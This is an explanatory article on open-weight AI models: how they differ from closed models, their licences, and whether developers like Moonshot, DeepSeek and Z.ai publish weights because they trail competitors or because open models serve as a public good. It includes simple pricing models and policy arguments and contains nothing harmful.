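# Open-weight AI as a catch-up strategy or a public good, and whether frontier open releases should continue

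## What an open-weight model is and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to requests. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others have published weights since 2023, and several publish the weights of their best model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them.

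Some people think developers openly publish their best models mainly because they are behind competitors, and will stop when they catch up or run out of money. Others see open models as a public good that should be maintained, with public money if necessary. A third group would restrict open releases at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models publicly available at a given date, because attackers can download the models too. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot, a Beijing company, released a very large model called Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the debate that followed in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

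### What a download makes possible

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that applies them. During training, the developer runs text through the program and adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. After training, the weights stay fixed. To answer a request (a step called inference), the program converts the request into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces the next piece of text. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can therefore run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, in files totaling 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, the page for a successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives two commands for starting the model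 on one's own server.

A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's service, or to a licensed partner's, and gets answers back. The developer can see the requests, set the price, change the model, withdraw it or turn the customer away. Someone with the weights can run the model on a machine with no outside connection and keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), compress it to fit smaller hardware or sell access to it. Much of the security argument starts from the fact that they can also train it to stop refusing requests.

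Kimi K3 shows a commercial difference between open and closed models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it because demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If the model had been closed, new customers would have had to wait. After the weights were released, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most at Moonshot's own price.

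Few individuals can do the same at home. A 1.56-terabyte model needs a rack of specialised chips, and people with less hardware have to use less capable models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top on a common index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below. Most people who use open-weight models rent them from one of several hosts.

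A release is also permanent, because the developer can delete its own page but not the copies other people have made. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that eight days after the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appeared, the main model had 94,403 downloads and a smaller version called Flash had 441,348. Other people had by then posted their own compressed versions, one of which had 74,544 downloads. One user may download a file many times, so these are not counts of separate owners, but a recall would need every owner to cooperate. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks copies were circulating on file-sharing networks.

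Licence terms give a developer little control over weights it has already released. Google's licence for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Google has no technical means of reaching a copy on a disconnected machine. A developer's real control comes before publication. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

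### Open weights, open source and the licences

Open-weight models are often called open source, but most are not. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it, under a licence that sets no limits on use. Weights alone are more like a finished program without its source code. Users can run and alter the model, but they cannot find out which documents it was trained on or repeat the training. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, describes openness as a spectrum in *Open Language Models* (2026). He places OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM at the open end, with Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data, in between. A Swiss public consortium has also released a national model with its weights, data and training code. These models are exceptions. Mozilla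 examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for.

Even official announcements often use "open source" loosely. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) mislabels Kimi K3 as open source in its title. Willison observed that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight".

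The licence determines what a downloader may lawfully do, and licences vary considerably among open-weight models. The permissive ones, mainly MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. They let anyone use, modify, sell and pass on the model if they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models use the MIT licence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own licences with added conditions, which Lambert sorts into revenue gates, branding rules and restrictions on use.

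Kimi K3's terms require some large companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The requirement applies to any company that sells access to models as a service and has total revenue, including that of affiliates, above $20 million over twelve months. It doesn't matter how much of that revenue comes from K3. Huxiu's *开源模型商业化转向* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, notes that a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling model access needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need one from the first day it offers K3. Firms that use K3 only internally are exempt. The requirement currently affects few companies besides the giants. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model output, took in about $7.7 million in 2025.

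The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that hosts models for others and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review, on terms that Z.ai sets, before any commercial use. As noze points out, this condition means GLM-5.3 does not meet the definition of open source, though the licence works like MIT for a firm of ordinary size.

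Branding rules are milder. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 licence asked products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Meta requires "Built with Llama" on products that use its Llama 4. Some licences also list forbidden purposes, including Meta's and the one the Chinese developer MiniMax uses for its M3 model. Courts have tested few of these terms, and Lambert says the branding rules have largely never stuck.

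A single developer may use several licences at once, so openness is better judged by model than by company. Alibaba places restrictions on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but releases the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Z.ai likewise released GLM-5.3 Flash under the standard MIT licence.

### From LLaMA to the current leaders

The main dates are these:

- **February 2023:** Meta releases LLaMA to researchers.
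- **January 2025:** DeepSeek publishes R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, by the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to then.
- **August 2026:** Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3, after holding the weights back for security work.

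In the fuller timeline in Lambert's lecture, all four models listed for 2023 come from Meta or the French company Mistral, and all four for 2026 come from China. The timeline is one person's selection and omits Meta's return to open weights in 2026 with Muse Spark Open, but the shift toward Chinese models is clear.

Closed models lead on capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November 2026, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that the top two also lead a separate index from the research group Epoch AI.

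Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model is currently well ahead of other open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' running comparison, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, with a score of 46. Tencent's Hy4 scores 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 and GLM-5.3 32.

The gap between the leading open and closed models depends heavily on which tests are used. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for the model, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with harder tests and more private questions, and the gap between the two models grew from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months.

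Open models do better when measured by use. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers are developers who choose among many models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The ranking strongly suggests that price-conscious developers like these models, but it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

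### Two claims about catching up

"Catch-up" can refer to two different claims, which people often conflate. The first is that a developer publishes a model's weights because it is behind, and would keep them private if it were ahead. The second is that publishing the weights lets other developers who are behind build on them instead of starting from nothing.

The claim about motive and the claim about effect could each be true without the other. A company with a comfortable lead might give its model away to sell more of something else, such as chips, and its rivals would still catch up. A struggling company might release a model to catch up, but the model could be so hard to use that no rival gained much from it.

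To judge why developers release open weights, one has to watch what they do as their position changes, because a single release seldom settles the question. Moonshot trailed the closed leaders when it published K3, but it was also turning customers away for lack of computing power, and publishing the model let other companies serve them. Either its lag or its shortage of computing power could explain the decision.

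Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits all of the improvement to further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. The weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 are public, so a rival could start from nearly the same place. It would still lack Z.ai's training environments and the computing power Moonshot used, which may be harder to get.

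A developer's motive for releasing a model and the public benefit of the release are separate questions. A release made out of self-interest can still benefit other people, and the developer may not release another model even if many people benefited from the first.

### Whether releases can continue and whether they should

A frontier open release is the publication of weights for a model at the frontier or within a few months of it. Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies. Such releases can continue only if some developer capable of building such a model still has a reason to give it away, the money to train the next one, and a government that permits it. Predicting whether those conditions will hold is separate from deciding whether the releases should continue, which is a question about benefits and harms that someone could answer without knowing about Moonshot's finances.

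The two questions can have different answers. Releases might continue for years even if they do more harm than good, or they might end for lack of money even if nearly everyone would have been better off with them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was arguing about the second question when he warned, in a post that Scientific American quotes, of "full AI communism" if open weights came to dominate. His employer sells closed models, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it. GLM-5.3 bears on both questions. Z.ai delayed its release, which showed that a developer can take a security risk seriously and still publish, but the capabilities that prompted the delay gave opponents of open releases an example of the danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that the episode had made both sides more credible.

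The idea of a public good connects the two questions. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using, such as the light from a lighthouse. Private firms tend to supply too little of these goods because they cannot charge the people who benefit, which is the usual argument for public funding. If open weights fit the description, frontier releases could be worth having and still stop once the companies behind them lose interest. Whether they fit is disputed, partly because a licence like Kimi K3's already formally excludes some users.

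## The case that developers release weights because they are behind

Shortly after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he thought Chinese companies published models that cost so much to train partly out of conviction and partly to win users while their models were second-best. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes his reasoning: "they know that very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China." This argument does not depend on Ball's larger claims about investment and state provision of AI.

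Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, largely agrees with Ball about how the Chinese releases began, though they disagree about whether a world full of open models would be a good one. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he wrote that most Chinese labs have much the same core strategy as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the most capable model they can. He thinks they first turned to open weights for practical reasons, because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, and a closed model from an unfamiliar company would have attracted little of these.

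The argument compares what a developer gives up by publishing its weights with what it gets back.

### What a trailing developer gives up

Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can sell access to the model, and the developer has to compete with them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a survey of possible motives by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, estimates that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million. Most American firms recover such costs by charging for inference.

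The first reason in the survey is that releasing weights costs a developer less than it appears to. Takshashila Institution notes that DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1. But that figure covers only the reasoning training that DeepSeek added to a base model it already had, and the institution's own estimate for 2026 is nearly 700 times larger. Even if training is cheap, that is a weak reason to release a model, because the developer has already spent the money by the time it decides. The decision then depends on how much the finished model could still earn if it stayed closed.

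A company with the second-best model can end up earning nothing from it. Suppose every buyer values the leader's model at 10 and the follower's at 8, and serving one buyer costs either company 1. Buyers choose the model whose value to them exceeds its price by more. The follower cannot charge less than 1 without losing money, and at that price a buyer comes out 7 ahead. The leader can offer buyers a slightly better deal by charging just under 3, so it wins every buyer and makes about 2 on each, while the follower makes nothing.

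If the follower publishes its weights, other hosts compete to sell its model, and the price stays at 1, where competition had already pushed it. The follower loses nothing, and neither does the leader, which still charges 3.

Suppose instead that the follower improves its model until buyers value it at 11. Its rival's best offer is a model worth 10 at its cost of 1, which leaves buyers 9 ahead. The follower can match that by charging 2, so it can take every buyer and make 1 on each. If it published the weights, other hosts would sell the same model for 1 and its margin would vanish. Release lost the follower no profit when its model was worth 8, and would have lost it none at 10, because competition between two equally good models pushes the price down to cost. Releasing the weights therefore reduces a developer's profit only when its model is better than its rival's.

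But having nothing to lose is not a reason to publish. The follower in the example earns nothing either way, and many real followers keep their weights private. When Lambert ranked the developers of the best public models in July, he put six behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of the model he listed, and Z.ai had already published its own. The other four, SpaceXAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, had kept theirs closed, although Alibaba had just said it would open its next model. The first three are American companies with ample money and established ways of reaching customers. Being behind is therefore not enough, and a developer must also need something that publication can bring.

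### Reach, reputation and trust

US export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Scientific American that the controls do not fully explain the Chinese preference for open weights but make releasing them more attractive. A company that publishes its model can reach customers through computers that other firms already own. Chan expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once the weights were out.

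Outsiders also contribute work. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) excerpts, in machine translation, a blog post in which a developer of Kimi K2 explained why Moonshot released the model's weights in July 2025. The developer wrote that within 24 hours of the release, volunteers had adapted K2 to run with Apple's MLX software and compressed it for smaller machines, which the team did not have the people to do itself.

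The same developer gave reputation as the first reason for releasing the weights. He wrote that K2 would have drawn far less attention as a closed service and might have been criticized even if it performed well. Reputation helps a young company hire. In the AI Proem interview *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian developers at Hugging Face, likewise says Chinese labs use openness to win attention and recruit talent.

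Releasing weights also helps with investors, who can have the model tested by people the company does not pay. Cathay Capital's *Behind the Term Sheet* (2026) lists community trust, recruitment and independent validation as the purposes of Moonshot's releases. Cathay has invested in Moonshot three times, so it has an interest in describing the releases this way, and most of its case for the investment is about how good and how cheap the models are. Still, Moonshot had a practical use for the attention. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*, the company had raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and was seeking up to $2 billion more while preparing for a possible Hong Kong listing.

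Publishing the weights makes the model itself more valuable to some buyers abroad, because they can use it without sending data to its developer. A European bank might refuse to send customer records to a company in Beijing but accept the same model on a server in Frankfurt. Cathay reports that data location comes up in every conversation with a large customer, and that Moonshot responds by having a regional partner run the model locally. Even so, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that buyers might not know what such a model contains or whether it sends data home.

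Catching up would weaken some of these motives more than others. A Chinese company that caught up with OpenAI would have less need to prove itself to recruits and investors, but it might still be short of chips. Foreign buyers who worry about trusting a Chinese company with their data would have the same worry about a better model. If the company releases weights mainly to earn trust abroad, catching up could even strengthen that motive, since it would have more foreign customers to win.

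### Cheapening a complement

Some companies publish models to sell something else. Joel Spolsky, who ran a software company, gave the classic account of this strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. The essay starts from the economist's idea of a complement, a product that people usually buy with another, as they buy petrol with cars. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when the complements of its products become cheap, and gains most when many competitors sell them as interchangeable goods with hardly any profit. Spolsky advised companies to "commoditize your complements".

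He used the idea to explain why hard-headed companies were paying for free software. IBM was moving into consulting, and clients who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the server software that delivers web pages. Transmeta made processors, so it paid Linus Torvalds to work on the free operating system Linux.

Spolsky did not think that companies always followed the strategy well, or deliberately. Sun sold hardware, yet its Java language let programs run on anybody's machine, which made Sun's own product easier to replace. He called his account of Netscape "a little bit tortured", because Microsoft was already giving away a browser. He admitted that Netscape's managers more likely did not understand the technology and went along with what their programmers wanted. Explanations of Moonshot's and Meta's releases could go wrong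 in the same way, because an outsider can nearly always find a strategy that would make a release sensible, even if nobody at the company had it in mind.

Nvidia is the clearest example in AI. It sells the chips that run models, and more people run models when the models are cheap. Bedor (2026) points out in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* that Nvidia does not care whether its chips run an expensive closed model or a free one. Nvidia also publishes its own models, the Nemotron family.

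Meta is a less clear case. Lambert places it among the supporters of open models who want to commoditise their complements, and a company that earns its money from advertising benefits when the AI tools people use to make posts and advertisements are cheap. Bedor suggests a more aggressive purpose. OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, and Meta or Google might find it worthwhile to spread free models without advertisements to stop that business from growing. This would be an attack on a competitor's product rather than an attempt to make a complement cheaper, but the method would still be to give models away.

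Such a company profits from publishing if the extra profit on the complement exceeds what it could have made from the model. A company with a weak model meets this condition easily because it has little model profit to give up. Lambardi, who studied why firms open their own code, gives the example of VisualAge, an IBM programming tool that was failing against its competitors. IBM turned it into an open project called Eclipse, which did well enough that Microsoft, the market leader, released a free, stripped-down version of its own tool.

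Being behind and selling products that benefit from cheap models thus reinforce each other as reasons to release weights, but a company can have one without the other. Nvidia leads in chips and would still profit from cheap models if Nemotron were the best model in the world, though it would then have to weigh model revenue against chip sales. Moonshot has no chips or advertising to sell, and its income comes from running the model it gives away.

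### When the follower cannot serve everyone

The launch of K3 seems at first to show that a follower can lose even less by releasing weights than the price example implies, because a company that is turning customers away would seem to lose nothing when someone else serves them. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions on 19 July 2026, reserving its capacity for existing subscribers, after user requests over the previous 48 hours far exceeded its projections. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) took the pause as a sign that Chinese firms struggle to serve a global audience. Moonshot published the weights eight days after the pause.

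That conclusion leaves out the effect on price. If the follower whose model is worth 8 has enough computers for only 20 of the 100 buyers, the leader, which can serve all 100, has two options. It can leave 20 buyers to the follower and charge the other 80 the full 10, earning a margin of 9 on each and 720 in total. Or it can cut its price to win all 100 buyers. It would then need a margin of 7.2 on each to earn the same 720, so it will not price below 8.2.

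A buyer who pays 8.2 for the leader's model comes out 1.8 ahead. The follower can offer the same gain by charging 6.2, which is the most it can charge without giving the leader a reason to cut its own price and take the whole market. At 6.2, the follower makes 5.2 on each of its 20 buyers, for a total of 104.

Publishing the weights would end this arrangement. Other hosts have the computers that the follower lacks, so every buyer could get its model for 1, and the leader would have to cut its price to 3. The follower's income would fall from 104 to zero. Its shortage of computers had protected that income, because it was not worthwhile for the leader to cut its price to compete with a firm that could serve only a fifth of the market.

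| Value of the follower's model (leader's is 10) | Buyers it can serve, of 100 | Price it can charge | Profit if closed | Profit from sales if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 6.2 | 104 | 0 |

In the last case the leader loses far more than the follower does. Its profit drops from 720 to 200, while the buyers' total gain rises from 36 to 700. That would suit a company that wanted cheap models or wanted to hurt the leader, but the follower earns nothing from its rival's losses. Scarce computing power favours release only if publication brings the follower more than 104 in some other way, such as fees from hosts or investment it would not otherwise have attracted.

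Moonshot can still seek fees from large hosts, because K3's licence requires them to reach a separate agreement with it, which may include payment. On the day of the release, most hosts matched Moonshot's price, whereas the hosts in the example would have undercut it at once. Willison gives that price as $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million produced (tokens are the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's input and output). The hosts may have been paying Moonshot, or they may have found so large a model expensive to run. First-day prices are also weak evidence of what hosts would charge three months later.

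K3 was not especially cheap either. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* compares the cost of running several models, at their highest settings, on a standard set of tests. K3 cost $0.95 per task, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though far below the $2.75 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.47. A follower with too few computers would probably charge near a leader's price, as K3's developer did. The comparison is rough, because a model that uses many tokens can be expensive to run even when each token is cheap, and Ball had said that K3 seemed very "token hungry".

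Moonshot presented K3 as an open-weight model at launch, before demand exceeded its forecasts, so the sudden shortage of computing power cannot have caused the decision to release the weights. A long-standing shortage could have, since Cathay describes access to computing power as the only limit on Moonshot's revenue growth, and Moonshot had by then been releasing its models openly for a year. Moonshot also had little reason to fear that customers would download K3 and stop paying, because few could afford the hardware, and it could keep selling subscriptions and paid access after other companies began hosting the model.

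### Conviction, culture and money from elsewhere

One objection is that some developers sincerely believe in openness. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He argued that secrecy protects a company only temporarily, and that its lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He also said that engineers take satisfaction in seeing others build on their work. He answered "We will not change to closed source" when the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had.

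Liang had little to lose by saying so, because he was behind and did not need revenue. In the same interview he estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, since his hedge fund paid for everything. An observer therefore cannot tell whether he made the promise out of conviction or because his circumstances made it easy to keep.

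Keeping the promise has since become more expensive. Minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he gave a hypothetical figure in the hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's revenue from business customers, and discussed a stock-market listing. DeepSeek had by then released every model since R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Its continued publishing with real income at stake is better evidence of conviction than the interview. It is still not decisive, because Liang expects American developers to keep their lead for now.

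DeepSeek's revenue also casts doubt on Ball's premise. Its customers pay for a model they could download or buy from another host. In February 2025, DeepSeek published figures that valued an average day's use of R1 at $562,027, more than six times what it cost to serve. The sum was theoretical, since much of that use was free, but the figures show how cheaply a skilled developer can run its own model. The price example assumed that every host had the same costs, but if DeepSeek can serve a request at half other hosts' cost, it can match their prices after a release and still make a profit.

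Moonshot also had paying customers. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile on an investment-research site, puts its annualised revenue at $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, before K3 appeared. According to Cathay, monthly revenue from an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, passed Moonshot's total for 2025 within twenty days of release. K2.5 cost about a fifth as much per token as the leading closed models. Some buyers evidently prefer a good model at a low price to the best one, but the example treated all buyers as alike.

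Ball's claim that very few people would pay is therefore wrong, or has become so, but a narrower version survives. All this revenue came from open models, and nobody knows how many of these customers would have trusted, or even heard of, a closed Kimi. Openness may have created the income that a company would later be tempted to protect by no longer releasing weights.

A second reply is that open release helps a company's research. The K2 developer thought that publication forced his team to build better models. Users of a closed chatbot see only its answers, so its maker can hide weaknesses behind dozens of specialised models and hand-built procedures. An open model has to be good without that help, because people download the model alone. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, published in Interconnect, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, argues that open release in China may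 have begun as a defensive business decision but has since become a self-sustaining cycle. Companies with money hire academic researchers who want to publish, their open work draws contributions, and the results attract more researchers. If that is right, Ball and Lambert could be correct about how the releases began, but their account could still be a poor guide to how they will end, because a company that closed its models might lose the researchers who made them good.

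This reply is plausible but hard to check from outside. Even if it is right, a company could keep its newest weights private and still release its older models and let its researchers publish papers on its methods.

Some companies, including Nvidia and Google, publish weights while earning very well from other businesses. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, uses the term "strategic market openness" for the reasons such firms have to let others use their models freely. He links these reasons to the contest for global leadership in AI and expects them to remain important, and perhaps become more so.

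The rich companies are a smaller exception than they appear. Scientific American observes that OpenAI and Google publish some models but reserve their most capable ones for paid services. The catch-up view predicts this, since a leader loses little by giving away a model it has already surpassed. Nvidia is a real exception to the claim that companies publish out of weakness, because it has a permanent reason to want models to be cheap, and that motive would outlast its lag. But Nvidia's models do not lead the field, and its motive differs from that of a developer that depends on selling its models, so its example cannot show what such a developer would do if it were ahead.

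### What should happen if the view is right

The claim that developers release weights because they are behind is worth testing only if some evidence could count against it. Without more detail, it fits almost any release, because all but one or two companies are behind at any given time.

The view's main testable prediction is that a developer that makes its money from its own models will stop publishing the best ones once it has a clear lead in something customers pay for. Matching its rivals should not be enough, since two equal models earn nothing in the price example. A high test score should not be enough either if customers would not pay more for what the test measures. The change could be gradual. A developer with growing revenue can delay its releases, hold back its largest model or require agreements from hosts, each of which protects some income while the company still calls itself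 open. Moonshot took a step of this kind with K3, after K2's licence had only required large users to display its name. One company's licence is weak evidence, though, and a firm might want payment from rich hosts whether or not it was catching up.

A developer's supply of computing power should affect its willingness to release weights, separately from the quality of its models. If Moonshot releases weights chiefly to make use of other firms' computers, it should become less willing to do so as it acquires enough of its own, even if its models rank no higher against competitors. If it releases them chiefly to reassure foreign customers, having more computers in China should make no difference. If a developer gained chips and kept releasing weights, that would weaken the first explanation but not the second.

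Companies that sell a complement to AI models should behave differently again. Nvidia should keep releasing models as long as cheap models increase demand for its chips, however good its own models become. Meta should release weights while it makes its money from advertising, and should lose interest if it starts to sell models or if its products come to depend on having a better model than its competitors.

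Two kinds of event would count heavily against the view. The first is that a developer with the best model, enough computers to serve its customers and nothing else to sell publishes that model under a permissive licence, then does the same with its next one. DeepSeek is the most likely to do this, because Liang has promised to. The second is that a developer closes its models while it is still far behind. It might do so because it ran out of money, but its lag could not explain the decision, since a company that loses little by publishing should not gain much by stopping.

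## The case that open models are a public good

An open release can be worth having whatever the developer's reasons for making it. On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations made that case to the American government in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the first signatories. They made most of the arguments that people associate with the term "public good", though they never used it. They wrote that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. They also argued that open weights lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier and keep the gains of AI from ending up "in a few hands".

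### Who signed the letter

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these companies, which sell closed models, would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Lichtenberg (2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

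Two of the three soon signed. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had quietly done so after publication, and Google, Amazon and SpaceX joined as well. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories. They included the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Nathan Lambert's publication Interconnects AI, but not Anthropic.

The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models private.

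Many signatories would also profit from what they recommend. Wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. Cloud companies could rent out models that others paid to train, and software firms could buy the output for less. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks self-interest has taken over the debate on every side. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026), he complains that participants seem to keep the debate shallow to avoid exposing complications that would hurt their own cause.

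The signatories have a stake in the matter, but they may still be right. They gave no figures, so the evidence has to come from other sources, and it is much better for some of their claims than for others.

### Research and independence from suppliers

The claim about research is the easiest to support. With the weights, a researcher can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, alter some of them to see how the output changes, retrain the model, and repeat the experiment years later on the same version. Researchers can't do this through a service that returns only text.

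Much of Lambert's case for open models rests on their value to research. In an interview with Turing Post, he said he did not believe they would ever catch up with closed ones, but called them "the engine for the next ten years of AI research". He thinks they allow a kind of exploration that companies cannot really nurture. If he is right, an open model can be well worth publishing even if it is a year behind closed ones.

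Developers can give researchers access to a model without publishing its weights. Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, used to work at the research centre GovAI. Its profile of her, *Elizabeth Seger*, describes one of her papers as weighing open release against "alternative methods for pursuing open-source objectives". A developer could, for example, let approved researchers study a closed model under supervision. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of such arrangements as they work now. The developer can watch what auditors do and withdraw their access, and researchers often cannot tell whether they are testing the version that customers use.

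For customers, the main benefit of open models is being able to leave a provider and keep using the same model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, the ability to inspect and modify a model, and control over how to run it among the reasons for adopting open models. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla records as the first such rise for an open model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another company hosting the same model or run it themselves, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or rebuild their products around a different model.

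Many customers find it hard to deploy open models. In a survey by the research firm SlashData for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, followed by security and compliance, then maintenance.

Downloading a model also protects customers only against losing that model. CFG, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese open models swap one dependency for another. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in Frankfurt, but if Moonshot decides not to publish the next model, that copy will gradually fall behind. How much that matters depends on the job. A model that translates forms well today will still do so in three years, but one that defends a network well today may not be able to stop new attacks.

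### Competition on price

Open models should lower prices, because competition among the companies hosting them limits what sellers of slightly better closed models can charge. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability cost about 60 times less in mid-2026 than the equivalent had 45 months earlier. It is unclear how much of that fall came from openness, because over the same period chips improved, developers learned to get the same results from smaller models, and closed developers competed with one another.

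A better comparison looks at open and closed models on the same date. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. This supports the claim by the letter's signatories that open models are often cheaper. Their claim that open models make the whole market cheaper has weaker support, because it depends on what the closed leader would have charged if the open model had not existed, and nobody has measured that.

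### Languages and uses without a market

Some groups are too small or too poor to attract a commercial developer. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

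Other projects start from a big company's free model. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national language model, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute publication. Without Gemma, Ukraine would have had to train a base model itself or rely on a foreign service in wartime.

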